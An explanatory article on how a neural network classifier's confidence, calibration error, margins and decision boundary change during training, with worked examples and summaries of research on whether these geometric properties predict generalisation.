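# How a neural network's confidence and decision boundary change during training, and whether their smoothness predicts generalisation

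## What are confidence, margins and the decision boundary, and what would it mean for them to predict generalisation?

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into cats, dogs and ships. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, which training sets using examples whose correct class is already known. The network is useful only if it also classifies new examples correctly. Researchers call this generalisation, and machine learning theory does not yet fully explain why large networks are so good at it. Some researchers have looked for an explanation in geometric properties that change during training: how confident the network is at each input, how far the data lie from the inputs at which its answer would change, and how simple or convoluted the border between its answers is.

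### Scores, confidence and the boundary

For every input x the network computes one raw score per class, the logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax formula turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ(x) = exp(zₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x))

The network's confidence at x is the largest of these probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use the term this way in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which examines whether confidence matches accuracy, for example whether 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are right.

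Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step. Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the correct class has probability exactly 1, which no finite logits can produce. Guo and colleagues point out that training can therefore keep lowering the loss by raising confidence, even after the network classifies every training example correctly.

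A network has a confidence at every possible input, including the vast majority that look nothing like the data. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The confidence landscape is the network's confidence as a function of position in that space. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie. It divides the space into decision regions, which are connected areas where the network predicts a single class. The decision surface consists of the regions and the boundary.

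Papers define the boundary slightly differently. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs where the logit difference F = zᵢ − zⱼ equals zero. This set includes inputs where a third class scores higher than both. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) also requires the tied scores to be the highest, so that crossing the boundary changes the prediction.

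According to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), the literature uses "margin" interchangeably for a difference between output scores, a distance in input space and a distance in the space of a hidden layer. The logit margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, and it is positive exactly when the network classifies the input correctly. The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point on the decision boundary. The logit margin is measured in units of score and the input margin in units of the input, such as pixel brightness, and the two need not change together.

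### A worked example

Take a classifier with two input numbers and two classes, whose logit difference is

F(x) = 0.3x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.5

With two classes, softmax gives the first class a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−F)), where F is the first class's logit minus the second's. In an example where F = 0.3x + 0.4y − 0.5, the decision boundary is the straight line F = 0. At the point (3, 4), F = 0.9 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 2, and the confidence is 0.88. The input margin is the point's distance from the boundary, which is F divided by the length of the weight vector. That length is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the margin is 2 / 0.5 = 4. The nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8).

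Multiplying all three numbers in the formula by 3 raises F at (3, 4) to 6 and the confidence to 0.998. The weight vector also becomes three times as long, so the point's distance from the boundary is still 6 / 1.5 = 4. The boundary has not moved, because 3F is zero exactly where F is zero. If the first class is the correct one, the cross-entropy loss at this point has dropped from 0.127 to 0.0025. Confidence can therefore rise, and the loss fall, while the boundary stays still. Guo and colleagues apply the reverse operation to overconfident networks, dividing all logits by a constant greater than 1, which lowers confidence without changing any predicted class.

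Within a single network, high confidence is also a poor guide to how far a point is from the decision boundary. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) plots a small network's confidence across the plane at successive stages of training, on a toy problem with two concentric classes. Confidence is soon close to 1.0 over a wide area, where points near the boundary have almost the same confidence as points far from it.

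In a deep network the boundary is not a line, and Mickisch and colleagues note that computing the exact input margin is in general intractable. They estimate it with DeepFool, which repeats the calculation above. At each step, DeepFool replaces the network with its best linear approximation around the current point and moves to the boundary of that approximation, stopping when the predicted class changes. The length of the total displacement is an upper bound on the input margin, since a shorter route may exist. Most published margins of deep networks are estimates of this sort.

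### Three things that "smooth" can mean

Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) call smoothness a "broad, vague, catch all term" in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*. In arguments about generalisation, the word refers to at least three properties, which belong to different objects.

Smoothness can describe how fast the output changes with the input. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) measures this with the input Jacobian norm, the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives of every class probability with respect to every input number. If one adds tiny random noise of variance ε to each input number, the expected squared change in the output is about ε times the squared norm. The norm is a local, average-case quantity, so its value depends on the input at which it is measured. Novak and colleagues give the example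 of x³ sin(x), which looks far more complicated than x but is practically zero between −0.01 and 0.01. The Lipschitz constant is the global, worst-case counterpart, defined as the smallest K for which the outputs at any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between those inputs. A very low K is not good in itself, since a function that gives the same output everywhere has K = 0 but cannot distinguish between classes.

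Smoothness can also describe the shape of the boundary. Paiton and colleagues measure curvature, which is how strongly the boundary bends at a given point in each direction along it. Zero curvature in all directions means the boundary is locally flat; positive curvature, in their convention, means it bows inward towards the data point. Other measures of shape are the boundary's area and its fragmentation, which is the number of separate pieces the decision regions break into. None of these measures depends on how steeply the scores change across the boundary.

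Finally, people describe the loss landscape as smooth or flat. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines this landscape as the graph of the training loss as a function of the weights. Sharpness is how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly. A common measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. This eigenvalue gives the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

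The loss landscape and the confidence landscape have different axes, but they are easy to confuse because papers draw both as coloured hills and valleys. For the CIFAR-10 network that Huang, Emam and colleagues trained in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019), the confidence landscape extends over 3,072 input numbers and the loss landscape over 269,722 weights. Each point of the loss landscape is a complete network with a complete confidence landscape, which many other points can share. Most modern networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones by zero. *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) explains that multiplying the weights of one layer in such a network by a positive constant and dividing those of the next by the same constant leaves every output unchanged. Huang and colleagues warn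 that this kind of rescaling does change naive measures of sharpness.

The worked example shows how much the three senses can differ. The table compares the original classifier with the version whose weights are three times as large, using (3, 4) as the only training example.

| Quantity | Original weights | Weights × 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the first class's probability at (3, 4) | 0.052 | 0.004 |
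| Steepest slope of that probability anywhere | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Curvature of the boundary | 0 | 0 |
| Sharpness of the loss (largest Hessian eigenvalue) | 2.7 | 0.06 |

The larger weights make the function smoother around the data point but rougher on the boundary, where the slope is greatest. The shape of the boundary doesn't change. The loss is more than forty times flatter because a confident prediction lies on the level part of the softmax curve. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, use the same effect to prove that networks with one input number can fit any set of labels, however noisy, with an arbitrarily flat loss. Theorems that connect these senses of smoothness need extra conditions. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, derives input smoothness from flatness and generalisation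 from input smoothness, but for square loss instead of cross-entropy, with a measure of flatness unaffected by rescaling, and under assumptions about how well the training data cover the input space.

### Generalisation, and what it takes to predict it

Test error is the share of new examples that a network gets wrong. The generalisation gap is its accuracy on the training data minus its accuracy on new data from the same source. A network that scores 70% on its training data and 68% on new data has a gap of 2 points, while one that scores 100% and 90% has a gap of 10, but the first makes more than three times as many mistakes on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, stress that classical learning theory puts limits on the gap, and that a small gap does not by itself make a classifier good. When training accuracy is perfect, the gap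 equals the test error, which is one reason many experiments, including most of those by Novak and colleagues, compare only networks with perfect training accuracy. If a measure predicts generalisation among these networks, it may track the gap, the test error or both, and such comparisons cannot show which.

The word "predicts" is also ambiguous. In its weakest sense, a measure predicts generalisation if the two correlate across a collection of trained networks. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compares some 40 measures on more than 10,000 trained networks. In that collection, the number of layers alone would correlate fairly well with the generalisation gap, yet it would be useless for choosing between two networks of equal depth. A stricter requirement is that the measure rank networks correctly when a single training choice,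 such as the batch size, varies and everything else stays fixed.

The strongest sense of "predict" is causal, meaning that changing the measured quantity changes generalisation. The obvious test is to add the quantity to the training loss and so reduce it directly. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why a negative result would be only weak evidence against a causal link. The extra term can make the network harder to train, and ordinary training may already reduce the quantity, in which case adding the term has no further effect.

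### Why a good fit explains nothing

This effort is needed because success on the training data does not account for success on new data, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with random ones and trained standard networks with the same settings they had used with the true labels. The label of one image now carried no information about the label of another, but the networks still fitted the data. The accuracies below come from runs without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or randomly altered copies of the images. Both are common regularisers, which discourage a network from fitting noise.

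| Network | Weights | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, an Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% accuracy on the training images and 0.11% on the test images. The networks even fitted images of random pixels.

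Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n distinct examples of d numbers each. The construction projects the examples onto a line so that no two coincide and places the kink of one ReLU unit just before each example. It then moves along the line, choosing each unit's output weight so that the network gives the next example its assigned label. For the CIFAR-10 training set, 2n + d is about 103,000, a small fraction of the number of weights in the networks in the table.

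In the classical explanation, as Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it, a learner generalises because it can choose only from a class of functions too limited to fit noise. A network that fits random labels has no such limit, and regularisers do not supply one. Switching off both regularisers lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy only modestly, from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, removing all regularisers lowered accuracy by 18 points, but the network still got 59.80% right, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

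A network can fit its training data perfectly and still generalise badly even when the labels are true rather than random. Huang and colleagues showed this with photographs of house numbers. They trained two networks with the same architecture and starting weights, one normally and the other with an added loss term that favoured wrong answers on extra images from the same source. Both networks classified 100% of the training images correctly, but the first scored 97.1% on the test images and the second 28.2%. Ordinary training somehow avoids such bad solutions. A tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well is called inductive bias.

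Smoothness is one candidate for what this bias favours. Sterkenburg and colleagues quote the statistician Mikhail Belkin's guiding principle of choosing the smoothest function "among those that fit the data perfectly". Belkin leaves open which notion of smoothness to use. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training may well have such a preference, but they object to the assumption that smoother or simpler solutions do better on new data. They point out that the classical theorems concern whole classes of functions, and they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual network. They argue that existing bounds based on margins or the size of the weights don't provide one, because these bounds also apply to whole classes and are typically too loose to rule anything out for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

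## How does a network's confidence change as it trains?

Confidence is easier to track during training than the other geometric properties because the network outputs it directly. Training with cross-entropy usually keeps raising confidence long after the network has fitted its training data. This rise brings confidence closer to the network's accuracy on the training data, but often takes it further from the network's accuracy on new data.

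### Why training keeps raising confidence

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss of an example with logit margin m is log(1 + exp(−m)). The slope of this loss with respect to m is −1 / (1 + exp(m)), which approaches zero as m grows but never reaches it. The slope is −0.12 at m = 2 and −0.0025 at m = 6. If each step of gradient descent increases m in proportion to the size of this slope, m keeps growing, but only roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps.

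The same holds with more classes. As *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out, confidence rises whenever the gap between the top logit and any other logit widens, provided the predicted class stays the same. Larger weights widen all the gaps, as in the earlier worked example. Weight decay limits this growth in confidence, because the penalty on larger weights eventually exceeds the reduction in loss.

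The constant upward pressure on confidence comes from the choice of loss. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, also trained networks with squared error, which pulls the correct class's logit towards 1 and the others towards 0. In a ten-class problem, a network that hits these targets exactly classifies every example correctly, but with a confidence of only e / (e + 9), or about 0.23. The networks they trained this way were severely underconfident.

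### Expected calibration error

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, for example 15 bins of equal width, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are right:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

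Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, which fall into two bins:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.08. Over all 100 predictions, average confidence is 0.83 and accuracy is 0.79. This difference is only 0.04 because the underconfidence in one bin partly cancels the overconfidence in the other, whereas ECE ignores the sign of each bin's gap.

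A classifier can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. With ten equally common classes, a network that always gives every class a probability of 0.1 has an ECE of zero but is right only 10% of the time. ECE also depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

### Overconfidence on new data

Guo and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2017 by comparing an old network with a newer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, had a test ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet, whose shortcut connections skip over layers, was more accurate, but its confidence was far higher than its accuracy, giving an ECE of 16.53%. ECE grew with depth and width and shrank with stronger weight decay, though the researchers did not claim that these factors cause miscalibration.

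They also followed a 110-layer ResNet through training. After they cut the step size at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the test loss fell and then began to climb, while the test error dropped from 29% to 27%. The network was choosing the right class more often, but its confidence was becoming a less accurate estimate of how likely it was to be right. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data, reduced the calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%.

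Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, traced the problem to the difference between training and test data. They trained a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, to tell cars from trucks using 10,000 synthetic images. Test ECE fell until about batch 608, when the network was well calibrated but still made many mistakes. Test error then kept falling while test ECE rose. By batch 992, most predictions had a confidence of at least 0.9. By batch 4,032, training error and training ECE were approaching zero, while test ECE was close to test error.

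The training and test ECEs diverge because the network is more accurate on its training images than on its test images. Suppose it classifies all its training images correctly and 80% of its test images. If it gives every image a confidence of 0.80, its test ECE is zero and its training ECE is 0.20. If training raises every confidence to 0.99, the training ECE falls to 0.01 and the test ECE rises to 0.19. No single confidence level gives a zero ECE on both sets, and training uses only the training set. On the misclassified test images, wider gaps between the logits make the network more confident in a wrong answer. If every confidence reached 1, the test ECE would equal the test error.

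Carrell and colleagues generalised this into two empirical claims: networks trained with cross-entropy are almost always well calibrated on their training data, and the difference between test and training ECE never exceeds the difference between test and training error. Both held throughout training for several architectures, including ResNets and vision transformers. Test ECE stayed low when they supplied fresh images in every epoch, so that the network could not fit a fixed set. They say that neither claim is universally true. The second claim only sets an upper limit on miscalibration, so a network with a large generalisation gap can still be well calibrated, and temperature scaling achieves this for many such networks.

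Recent work has found the same order of events elsewhere. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that various models are better calibrated early in training than later, with a ResNet-50 as its detailed example. In *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026), validation loss and ECE reach their best values early in ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10 and then worsen. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for logistic regression, which amounts to a network without hidden layers. If the true class probabilities have the form that the model uses, gradient descent is calibrated when stopped early but not when run forever.

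*No Free Efficiency* notes that rising confidence can improve calibration where the network was underconfident, but does harm when confidence grows faster than correctness. Calibration also depends on architecture. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that recent image models without convolutions were among the best calibrated.

### Calibration and class separation are best at different times

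If confidence can get worse while accuracy improves, the test loss must combine two kinds of error. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) separates them into refinement error and calibration error. Refinement error measures how poorly the network's outputs separate the classes. It is the loss that would remain after the best possible relabelling of the outputs, which replaces each output with the true class frequencies among the inputs that receive it. Calibration error is the loss that this relabelling would remove.

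Nobody can compute the ideal relabelling from a finite sample, so the researchers approximate it with temperature scaling. After each epoch they fit the temperature on validation data, then count the reduction in loss as the calibration error and the remaining loss as the refinement error. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their minima at different epochs. Validation loss was lowest at an epoch that minimised neither error, and the refinement error kept falling after it.

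A simple model shows why the two need not coincide. Take two classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, and a linear classifier with weight vector w. Berta and colleagues show that two numbers determine its behaviour. The "expertise level" a measures how well the direction of w matches the ideal direction, and the error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The "confidence level" is the length of w, scaled to account for the spread of the data. The classifier is calibrated exactly when the two numbers are equal. If a = 2, the error rate is 16%, whatever the length of w. If the confidence level is then 4, the classifier is overconfident, and halving the weights calibrates it without changing any predicted class.

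The practical advice is to stop training when refinement is best and correct the confidence afterwards. In tests with two ResNet designs on three image datasets, with ten training runs on each, this gave a lower test loss than stopping at the lowest validation loss and then applying temperature scaling. It also helped on most of the larger datasets in a collection of 196 tables of mixed data, but results on small or easy datasets were noisier. The overall level of confidence is therefore a weak predictor of test error.

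### Calibration and sharpness during training

Morosini and colleagues connect confidence to the shape of the loss landscape. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and tracked ECE and sharpness throughout. They measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that leaves out the curvature of the logits. Training ECE and sharpness both started small and rose as training entered the edge of stability, the phase in which sharpness hovers around the largest value that is stable for the step size. They then peaked at around the same time and fell together.

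The researchers repeated this with five optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes, at four step sizes each. They used gradient descent, SGD, AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and Muon, which evens out the size of the update across directions. They also used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes the gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher in order to steer training toward flat regions. The table gives the average correlation between ECE and sharpness over training.

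| Optimiser | Training ECE | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SGD | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A calibration measure that does not use bins gave nearly the same figures. Muon's results varied so much with the step size (standard deviation 0.28 on test data) that the negative value is indistinguishable from zero. Muon brought the training ECE close to zero, but the test ECE remained high.

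High correlations over time are weak evidence of a causal link, since any two curves that rise and fall over the same period will correlate. The paper's comparison of optimisers also counts against the simplest causal explanation, that flatter regions produce better calibration. SAM kept sharpness lower than gradient descent and SGD, but its ECE peaked at a similar height. Muon's ECE peaked much lower, although it didn't stay in flat regions. BulkSGD, a variant of SGD that removes the part of each step along the directions of highest curvature, also had a much lower peak, even though its sharpness rose into the thousands. Morosini and colleagues conclude that calibration on the training data depends more on how the optimiser moves through sharp directions than on how flat a region it ends up in.

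Their theorem explains the link through the logit margin. Let K be the number of classes and Q the average of exp(−m) over the training examples, where m is each example's logit margin. If the network classifies every training example correctly, then

Q / K ≤ ECE ≤ (K − 1) · Q

When every prediction is right, the accuracy in every bin is 1, so ECE is the average of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. By the softmax formula, 1 − p = S / (1 + S), where S is the sum of exp(zⱼ − z) over the wrong classes j and z is the correct class's logit. S has K − 1 terms, and the largest is exp(−m), where m is the margin, so S lies between exp(−m) and (K − 1) · exp(−m). Since S / (1 + S) is at most S, 1 − p is at most (K − 1) · exp(−m). Since the margin is positive, every term of S is below 1, so 1 + S is below K and 1 − p is greater than exp(−m) / K.

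For ten classes and a margin of 5 on every example, the theorem bounds ECE between 0.0007 and 0.06. The range is wide, but both bounds shrink exponentially as the margins grow. Sharpness has an upper bound proportional to the same Q, provided that the logits are not too sensitive to changes in the weights. ECE and sharpness therefore both approach zero as the margins grow.

This explains the shared decline at the end of training better than it explains the shared rise. Before the network has fitted its training data, only the upper bounds hold, and they are too loose to be useful. When the logits are all about equal, as they often are at the start, Q is about 1 and the upper bound for ten classes is 9, but ECE cannot exceed 1. The observed rise also seems to conflict with Carrell and colleagues' claim that training ECE is close to zero throughout training. They do not define "close", and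 the two groups used different networks, data and optimisers, so the disagreement may be one of degree.

The theorem's condition fails on test data as soon as the network misclassifies one example, because that example has a negative margin. The loss does not correct such errors, because it is computed only on the training set. Morosini and colleagues add that a large margin at a training image may collapse when the image changes slightly, in which case it does not ensure that similar test images are classified correctly. Their method, CalMO, therefore adds two penalties to the cross-entropy loss. The first penalises differences between the predictions for an image and for a slightly altered copy chosen to raise the loss. The second penalises the slope of the logit margin with respect to the input. The paper calls this term "flatness", but it concerns smoothness in input space, not the flatness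 of the loss landscape.

They tested CalMO by training a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps, with these results on test data:

| Optimiser | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, CalMO | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 80.1% | 0.081 | 0.056 |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 83.2% | 0.061 | 0.045 |
| Muon | 80.3% | 81.7% | 0.065 | 0.019 |
| SAM | 85.0% | 85.2% | 0.020 | 0.017 |

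CalMO raised training ECE slightly, from 0.000–0.006 to 0.004–0.014, but lowered test ECE for every optimiser. The improvement with SAM was smaller than the variation between runs. With SGD, accuracy rose by almost five points, so part of the gain in calibration may come from a smaller generalisation gap. Muon is the most convincing case, because ECE fell by more than two thirds while accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, and neither penalty alone reduced it nearly as much. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently, had a lower ECE than CalMO with SGD (0.029) and AdamW (0.042).

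### Confidence away from the data

ECE describes confidence only on training or test inputs, which occupy a tiny part of the input space. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) studied the rest by estimating the dimension of high-confidence regions, the sets of inputs for which a network gives one class a probability above some threshold.

Fort and colleagues' method relies on the fact that two random flat sets generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space. In three dimensions, for example, a random line almost always meets a random plane but almost always misses another random line. To measure the region of inputs to which a network gives a target class a high probability, they took a training image of a different class and cut a random flat slice of dimension d through it. They then used gradient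 descent to search the slice for an input in that region. If the search typically begins to succeed at d = 50, the region has an effective dimension of about 3,072 − 50 = 3,022, where 3,072 is the dimension of the input space. For a ResNet-20 with over 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, the regions of all ten classes had effective dimensions above 3,000. A search in a few dozen random directions is therefore enough to turn almost any image into one that the network confidently assigns to the wrong class.

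This dimension changed unevenly during training. In the first epochs it depended heavily on the random starting weights. In an intermediate stage it was low because high-confidence regions were hard to find, and towards the end of training it grew for every class. Fort and colleagues do not know why.

At the end of training, the dimension was generally higher in networks that generalised better. It rose with the width of the network and with the size of the training set, from 250 to 50,000 images, and it was lower for networks trained on random labels. Averaging the predictions of several networks, however, improved performance but lowered the dimension, and larger ensembles had lower dimensions. A high dimension is therefore not necessary for good generalisation.

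Even further from the data, high confidence follows mathematically from the ReLU architecture. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, start from the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, within each of which every logit is a linear function of the input. If an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number α, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on the logits change at constant rates, so the gap between the fastest-rising logit and the others grows without limit and confidence approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have logits with identical slopes in that last region. Temperature scaling only delays the effect, since it divides the logits by a constant. In radial basis function networks, the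 logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from the data all the bumps approach zero, so every class ends up with about the same probability.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a limited range, so Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on blurred random noise within that range. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on test images and 0.825 on noise. When they searched near each noise image for the input with the highest confidence, the average rose to 1.000, although the inputs they found still looked like noise.

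They then trained the network to give low confidence on noise images and on the highest-confidence inputs that a search found near them. Average confidence fell to 0.100 on the noise images, the lowest value possible with ten classes, and to 0.112 on the inputs from the search. Confidence on test images barely changed, and the test error fell from 8.87% to 8.44%. On three other datasets the test error changed by less than 0.3 percentage points. Networks with almost the same test error can therefore have very different confidence away from the data, so you cannot tell from that confidence alone how well a network classifies new examples of the kind it was trained on.

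## Does training push the decision boundary away from the data?

Confidence can rise while the decision boundary stays where it is, so confidence curves do not show whether training moves the boundary. Researchers who measured the distance from images to the boundary found that this distance shrinks for most of training. Their finding can be consistent with proofs that gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards solutions that maximise a kind of margin, because that margin equals the distance in input space only for the simplest classifiers.

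### The maximum-margin theorem for linear classifiers

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers that choose between two classes by the sign of w · x, where w is the weight vector and x the input. The boundary is the flat surface through the origin perpendicular to w. They assumed the data are separable, meaning that at least one w classifies every training example correctly. Usually infinitely many do. Among these, the maximum-margin classifier is the one whose boundary is farthest from the nearest training example.

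Suppose one class contains the points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and the other contains (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). A boundary perpendicular to (1, 0) separates the classes but is only 0.5 from the nearest points. A boundary perpendicular to (1, 1) is √2 (about 1.41) from all four points, the largest possible distance to the nearest point for a boundary through the origin. Cross-entropy has no term that rewards this distance, and a long enough weight vector w in either direction brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

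Soudry and colleagues nevertheless proved that gradient descent turns w towards the maximum-margin direction, from any starting point and with any sufficiently small fixed step. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set. The first term grows without limit, so the remainder becomes negligible relative to it.

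This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Once all logit margins are large, each step of gradient descent adds to w a weighted sum of the training examples, with the sign of one class reversed. An example with logit margin m has a weight of about exp(−m), so an example with a margin of 5 counts about 150 times as much as one with a margin of 10. When w has doubled in length, these margins are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary influence w, and they give it the maximum-margin direction.

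The boundary moves away from the data very slowly. After t steps, the loss is proportional to 1/t, but the gap between the boundary's distance from the nearest example and the best possible distance is proportional to 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of 1,000 but only halves the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes late training as lengthening the weight vector while its direction slowly rotates.

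Soudry and colleagues found a similar pattern in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the length of the last layer's weight vector grew from 13.6 to 27.5, and the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 as the network became more confident in its remaining mistakes. The theorem depends on the optimiser. On a small artificial data set, Adam, which AdamW is based on, also fitted every example but did not converge to the maximum-margin direction.

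### The extension to deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a related result for networks in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies every logit by c^L, for some fixed L. A ReLU network with L layers has this property if it has no bias terms (adjustable constants added to each unit's input). Scaling up the weights enlarges the network's logit margins without changing any prediction. Lyu and Li therefore study the normalised margin, which is the smallest logit margin in the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the vector of all weights.

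Their theorem applies once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and its difference from the exact normalised margin tends to zero. The proof separates changes in the length of the weight vector from changes in its direction, and shows that the smoothed margin rises whenever the direction changes. The unnormalised logit margins grow in proportion to log t, as in the linear case.

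Any direction the weights converge to satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which every maximum of the normalised margin must satisfy. These conditions guarantee the largest possible margin for a linear classifier but not for a deep network, so gradient descent on a deep network may end at a direction whose margin is far below the maximum.

Lyu and Li tested the prediction on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a step size that grew as the loss shrank. Between epochs 38 and 10,000, the normalised margin of a convolutional network rose about 21-fold, from 0.0000565 to 0.00118. Accuracy on test images fell from 99.3% to 99.1%.

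### Measuring the distance with DeepFool

The theorems measure margins relative to the size of the weights. Researchers usually measure distances in input space with DeepFool, the method of repeated linear approximation described earlier. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) designed it to find adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network misclassifies them.

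For two classes with logit difference F, DeepFool moves from the current input x by

r = −F(x) ∇F(x) / ‖∇F(x)‖²

where ∇F is the gradient of F with respect to the input. This is the shortest move to the boundary if F is linear. Otherwise DeepFool recomputes the gradient at the new position and repeats. Take F(x) = x² − 1 with a single input number, starting at x = 3. The nearest boundary point is x = 1, at a distance of 2. At x = 3, F is 8 and its slope is 6, so the first step covers 8/6 = 1.33 and reaches 1.67. The second step covers 0.53 and reaches 1.13, and two more steps come within 0.0001 of the boundary. DeepFool then lengthens the total displacement by 2% to land on the other side.

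With more than two classes, DeepFool computes the linearised distance to the boundary with each rival class and moves towards the nearest. Because it chooses each step without looking ahead, it gives only an upper bound on the distance. For a CIFAR-10 network with 11.5% test error, DeepFool changed images by an average of 2.3% of their length as vectors. A much slower method, which solves a series of optimisation problems for each image, needed 2.4%. The fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss, needed 12%, which would place the boundary about five times as far away as DeepFool's estimate.

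### Images end up closer to the boundary

Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to track the average distance of training and test images from the decision boundary at each epoch. Their main example is a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Before training, the images lay very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped in the first epoch, then fell, steeply at first and more gradually later, and never returned to its first peak. The pattern was similar for training and test images. The researchers report the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but their graphs cover only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and they say in a closing notice that a later version will include the CIFAR-10 results.

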